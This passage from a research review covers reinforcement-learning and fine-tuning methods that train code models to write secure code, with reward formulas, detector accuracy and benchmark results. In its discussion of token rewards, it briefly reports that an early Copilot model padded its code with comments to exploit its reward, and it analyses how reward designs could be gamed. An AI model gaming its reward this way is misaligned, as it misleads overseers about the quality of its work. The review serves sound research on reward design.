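The training prompts are based on real vulnerable code. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists several software projects in which similar code might appear, then writes an ordinary-looking request that is likely to lead a programmer to introduce the same flaw. One request is for a function that creates a folder for build files inside a workspace. If the function checks the path carelessly, it could create the folder outside the workspace. This process produced 24,000 prompts covering 24 CWEs and five languages.

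The detector is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 37,000 labelled pieces of code with explanations written by GPT-4.1, then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Every coding prompt was built around a known CWE, so the detector is given the specific flaw to check for.

Even so, the detector makes many mistakes. Across four collections of labelled code, its average recall was 81.2% and its average precision 59.4%. GPT-4.1 had about the same precision but lower recall. If half the programs in those collections are vulnerable, the detector wrongly flags about 56% of the safe ones. On one collection, PrimeVul, its precision was only 50%, which is no better than guessing under the same assumption.

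A detector this poor can still steer training toward secure code. At those average error rates, a secure program passes 44% of the time and a vulnerable one 19% of the time. SecCoderX gives 2 points for a pass, so secure code averages 0.88 points and vulnerable code 0.38. If the errors are random, they slow learning but partly cancel out over thousands of programs.

Consistent detector errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the detector always passes a query built by joining strings if the code first doubles every apostrophe in the input, a partial defence that fails in some databases. That query then gets the same reward as a parameterised one, so if it starts out more common, the reward doesn't favour replacing it. Training might even make it more common, because a failing query is easy to change into this form. A detector's average accuracy doesn't show how many such patterns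 there are.

### Staying close to the old program

Writing tests for 24,000 prompts would have cost too much, so SecCoderX has no direct check that the code works. Instead, the reward compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same prompt before training:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Correct formatting earns *r*_fmt = 1, and passing the detector earns *r*_vul = 2. The length term *r*_len is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The structure term *r*_ast, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the old program's grammatical structure the new one keeps.

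If the old login function built its query by joining strings, reproducing it scores 2 points. A parameterised version of similar length that keeps 80% of the structure scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1.8 = 7.6. The empty function, which keeps 5% of the structure, scores −3.2, so the reward penalises it without running any code.

The formula can penalise a secure program more than a vulnerable one when the fix needs a lot of new code. For example, a ten-line function that opens files might need six more lines to check the folder. The secure version is 60% longer, so *r*_len is −2, and if it keeps 90% of the old structure, its total is −6.6. A vulnerable program of the same length gets −1, because the last term disappears when *r*_vul is 0. At this length, the secure program's total also falls as it preserves more of the original structure.

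Wu and colleagues tested three models on CyberSecEval and CWEval. Their main score, the effective safety rate, resembles the secure-and-correct rate but gives partial credit to secure programs that partly work. On CWEval the credit depends on tests, and on CyberSecEval on a grade from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the averages of the two benchmarks:

| Model | Start | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
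|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

The paper's headline gain of about 10% is relative; SecCoderX added between 2 and 3.5 percentage points. On CWEval alone, CodeLlama got slightly worse. Without the detector's reward in training, the 7B Qwen model lost 2.6 of the 3.4 points it had gained, so most of its improvement came from the detector.

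SafeCoder and ProSec raised the share of code that passed CyberSecEval's security check for all three models, but they also made much more of the code useless. ProSec cut the average functionality score of the 7B Qwen model from 57% to 37%, and SafeCoder cut it to 40%. *PurpCode* reports a similar result for SafeCoder but not for ProSec. In its tests on a 14B model, ProSec raised the CWEval score from 48% to 56% and slightly improved general programming.

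Part of the disagreement may come from how Wu and colleagues reproduced ProSec. The method is supposed to train a model on pairs made from its own mistakes, but for the 7B Qwen model they used pairs that ProSec's developers had made from CodeLlama's. This mismatch can't explain the losses on CodeLlama itself, where functionality fell from 39% to 21%. Whether ProSec damages working code is unsettled and may depend on the model.

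### Rewarding the tokens that matter

GRPO gives a whole program one advantage, so it has the dilution problem that the previous section described for DPO. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, tried to correct this in a system called SRCode. It uses PPO with a separate reward for each token:

$$r(t_j) = r_{\text{orig}}(t_j) + r^{+}(t_j) + r^{-}(t_j)$$

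Here *r*_orig comes from an ordinary reward model. A much larger "teacher" model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a defence. Each marked token earns *r*⁺ = 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability anywhere, *r*⁻ spreads a penalty evenly over the whole program, because a missing check doesn't correspond to any particular token.

Rewarding each token gives the model an incentive to pad its code. A six-token fix receives a reward of 1.2 and a thirty-token check receives 6, although the short fix may be just as safe. The early Copilot model that padded its code with comments had learned to exploit a similar weakness. SRCode's scores on general programming held steady or rose, which suggests that any padding did not break the code.

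The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, mostly in C and C++, and tested each part of the method on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The CWEval scores below fit 52 tasks with one program each, so the third column converts them into tasks:

| Training | CWEval, C and C++ | Tasks solved (calculated) | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 15 | 61.9% |
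| PPO without token rewards | 26.9% | 14 | 65.8% |
| PPO with token rewards | 34.6% | 18 | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 17 | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 16 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 20 | 74.8% |

Quan and colleagues stress that ordinary PPO lowered the CWEval score, but each drop was a single task. The full method solved five more tasks than the original model. Even if it also solved every task the original model did, that gain falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). The token rewards look promising because they helped on every test in the table, with and without fine-tuning.

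In one of the researchers' examples, the task was to read an array position from text and return −1 if the text was invalid. The code from the model trained with ordinary PPO checked the position correctly but shut down the whole program when the check failed, so anyone could crash it with bad input. The code from SRCode's model made the same check and returned −1.

Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's ability to detect flaws limits the method. If the teacher misses a kind of flaw, its scores can't train the student to avoid it.

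### Picking the best of twenty programs

A security score can also be useful without retraining the model that writes the code. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a *process reward model*, which scores an answer piece by piece rather than only at the end. It is a 7B Qwen coding model that scores each block of a program from −1 (vulnerable) to 1 (secure), based on that block and everything before it.

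The training data consisted of vulnerable functions and their repairs, with the blocks that each repair changed marked. It excluded BigVul, a popular dataset, because BigVul's vulnerable examples were about three times as long as its safe ones, and the model could have learned to use length as a sign of vulnerability.

The score for a whole program gives extra weight to its worst blocks:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

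Suppose a program has two safe blocks that each score 0.9 and a query built by joining strings that scores −0.8. Their ordinary average is 0.33, which looks acceptable. With τ = 1, the query gets 73% of the weight, and *R* is −0.35.

To test the ranking, the researchers had a model write 20 programs for each CWEval task and selected one. The table shows how often the selected program was both secure and correct:

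| Model writing the code | Chosen by the model's own probability | Chosen by a general process reward model | Chosen by SecCodePRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.7% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 41.6% | 47.9% | 54.6% |

About half of the gain was available from any competent reward model, even one with no security training, and the rest came from SecCodePRM's training. The selected programs also worked more often. For the 30B model, functional correctness rose from 67% to 78%, so the ranking did not improve security by favoring broken code. Generating twenty programs to get one would be hard to justify for a completion that must appear while the developer types.

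SecCodePRM can judge unfinished code, so it could also supply rewards during training before a program is complete. Yu and colleagues suggest this use, but in their code-generation experiments they only use it to rank candidates. Its accuracy also varies widely between datasets. It was 97% on PrimeVul's pairs and 72% on SVEN.

### Security reasoning without a reward

All these systems depend on a detector or reward model. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) got comparable or larger gains with supervised fine-tuning alone, on models that already reason before answering.

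The researchers took a tenth of a large public set of programming problems and used GPT-4o mini to select the 1,327 problems whose solutions might contain a vulnerability. DeepSeek R1 then solved each problem under detailed instructions to list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code, and revise it to remove any flaws. The researchers trained other models on R1's reasoning and code, with the instructions removed from the prompts, so the models learned to consider security even when the prompt didn't mention it. The whole process cost less than $100 for a 32B model.

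One example is a request for a function that returns "Welcome" and a user's name for display on a web page. An attacker could register a name that contains a script, which would then run in other people's browsers. QwQ 32B, one of the models in the study, did not address this risk. When reminded to write secure code, it stripped spaces from the name, which does not stop the attack. After the training, it identified the risk without a reminder and neutralised any code in the name.

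On CWEval, QwQ's secure-and-correct rate rose from 48.2% to 62.2%, and the average gain across four models was 9 points. On BaxBench, which tests complete server programs, the average gain was only 2 points, and QwQ reached 22%. General programming performance changed by between −6.8% and +2%.

Wang and colleagues also tested PurpCode's model on all of CWEval's languages. It scored 30.9%, below the 48% that *PurpCode* reports for Python alone. In a similar test by Quan and colleagues, the 14B version scored 52% in Python and 25% in C and C++. PurpCode's security training concentrated on Python, so what the model learned may not have transferred to other languages, or C and C++ may be harder.

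QwQ's 14-point gain exceeds any CWEval gain reported for PurpCode, SecCoderX or SRCode. The starting models and languages differ, so this doesn't show that imitation works better than reinforcement learning, but it does mean that nobody has yet shown the security reward to be necessary. A direct test would train one copy of a model on R1's reasoning and another copy with a security reward, then attack the code that each one writes.

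### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that models can already write secure code and only need the right reward to bring out this ability. GRPO offers some support for this conclusion because it can only reinforce programs that the model has written.

The effect of a security reward depends on how often the model already writes the secure version. SecCoderX has the model write ten programs per prompt. If the model writes the parameterised query 20% of the time, 89% of these groups of ten will include at least one. At 1%, only about 10% of groups will, and at 0.1%, only 1%. A reward can therefore make the model use an occasional defence regularly, but it will do little for a defence that the model almost never writes. The defence against log injection, which nearly every model in the CWEval tests got wrong, may be such a case. The model would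 first need to see the defence in an example or a rule, which is the purpose of PurpCode's first stage.

The ranking experiments suggest that secure versions of common tasks are rarely missing. On the SVEN tasks, Yu and colleagues found that a perfect choice among ten candidates would have been secure 92% of the time. The baseline choice was secure 71% of the time and the best ranking 85%. (These figures don't require the code to work.)

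SecPI's training, too, probably activated knowledge the models already had, since 1,327 examples are very few for teaching 78 kinds of flaw from scratch. But some of the knowledge may have been new, because the examples came from R1, a stronger model than most of those trained on them.

Wang and colleagues trained QwQ only on injection flaws and tested it on memory errors to see whether the improvement would carry over. It did, and training on memory errors also improved results on injection flaws. The size of the gain on memory errors is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 9.9 points and its table gives 8.9. The table also appears to have two rows swapped, since it lists more programs as both secure and correct than its reported rate of security among working programs allows.

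In the Kabanov study, some agents named the right defence in their threat model but left it out of the code, so knowledge and attention do not fully explain insecure code. A reward for the finished program at least penalises that omission, whereas training on good reasoning might produce a better plan that the model still fails to carry out. This is perhaps the strongest reason to expect the two approaches to work well together.

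### Small models and deployed assistants

Most of the models in these experiments have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion. Before this training, their code has many flaws that a stronger model would avoid. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the best SecCoderX models had an effective safety rate of 34% on CWEval, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1 without this training. The same reward might improve a 2026 flagship model much less. It might also improve it more, because a stronger model writes secure code more often, which gives the training more secure samples to reinforce.

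The tasks are also small. Apart from BaxBench, nearly all the tests involve writing one function or a short program. An agent that edits a large project can make a mistake in one file that becomes dangerous only because of code in another file. None of these detectors has scored a whole working session.

None of the public accounts of how GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI train their coding models reports a security reward of this kind.

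PurpCode has been tested under the conditions closest to real attacks. It won the defenders' prize in an Amazon contest in which five university teams attacked coding models built by five others. On 1,000 conversations that the attackers had written to defeat a smaller PurpCode model, the 32B version avoided vulnerable code 78% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Sonnet 4. This evaluation used CodeGuru, the same analyser used to train PurpCode.
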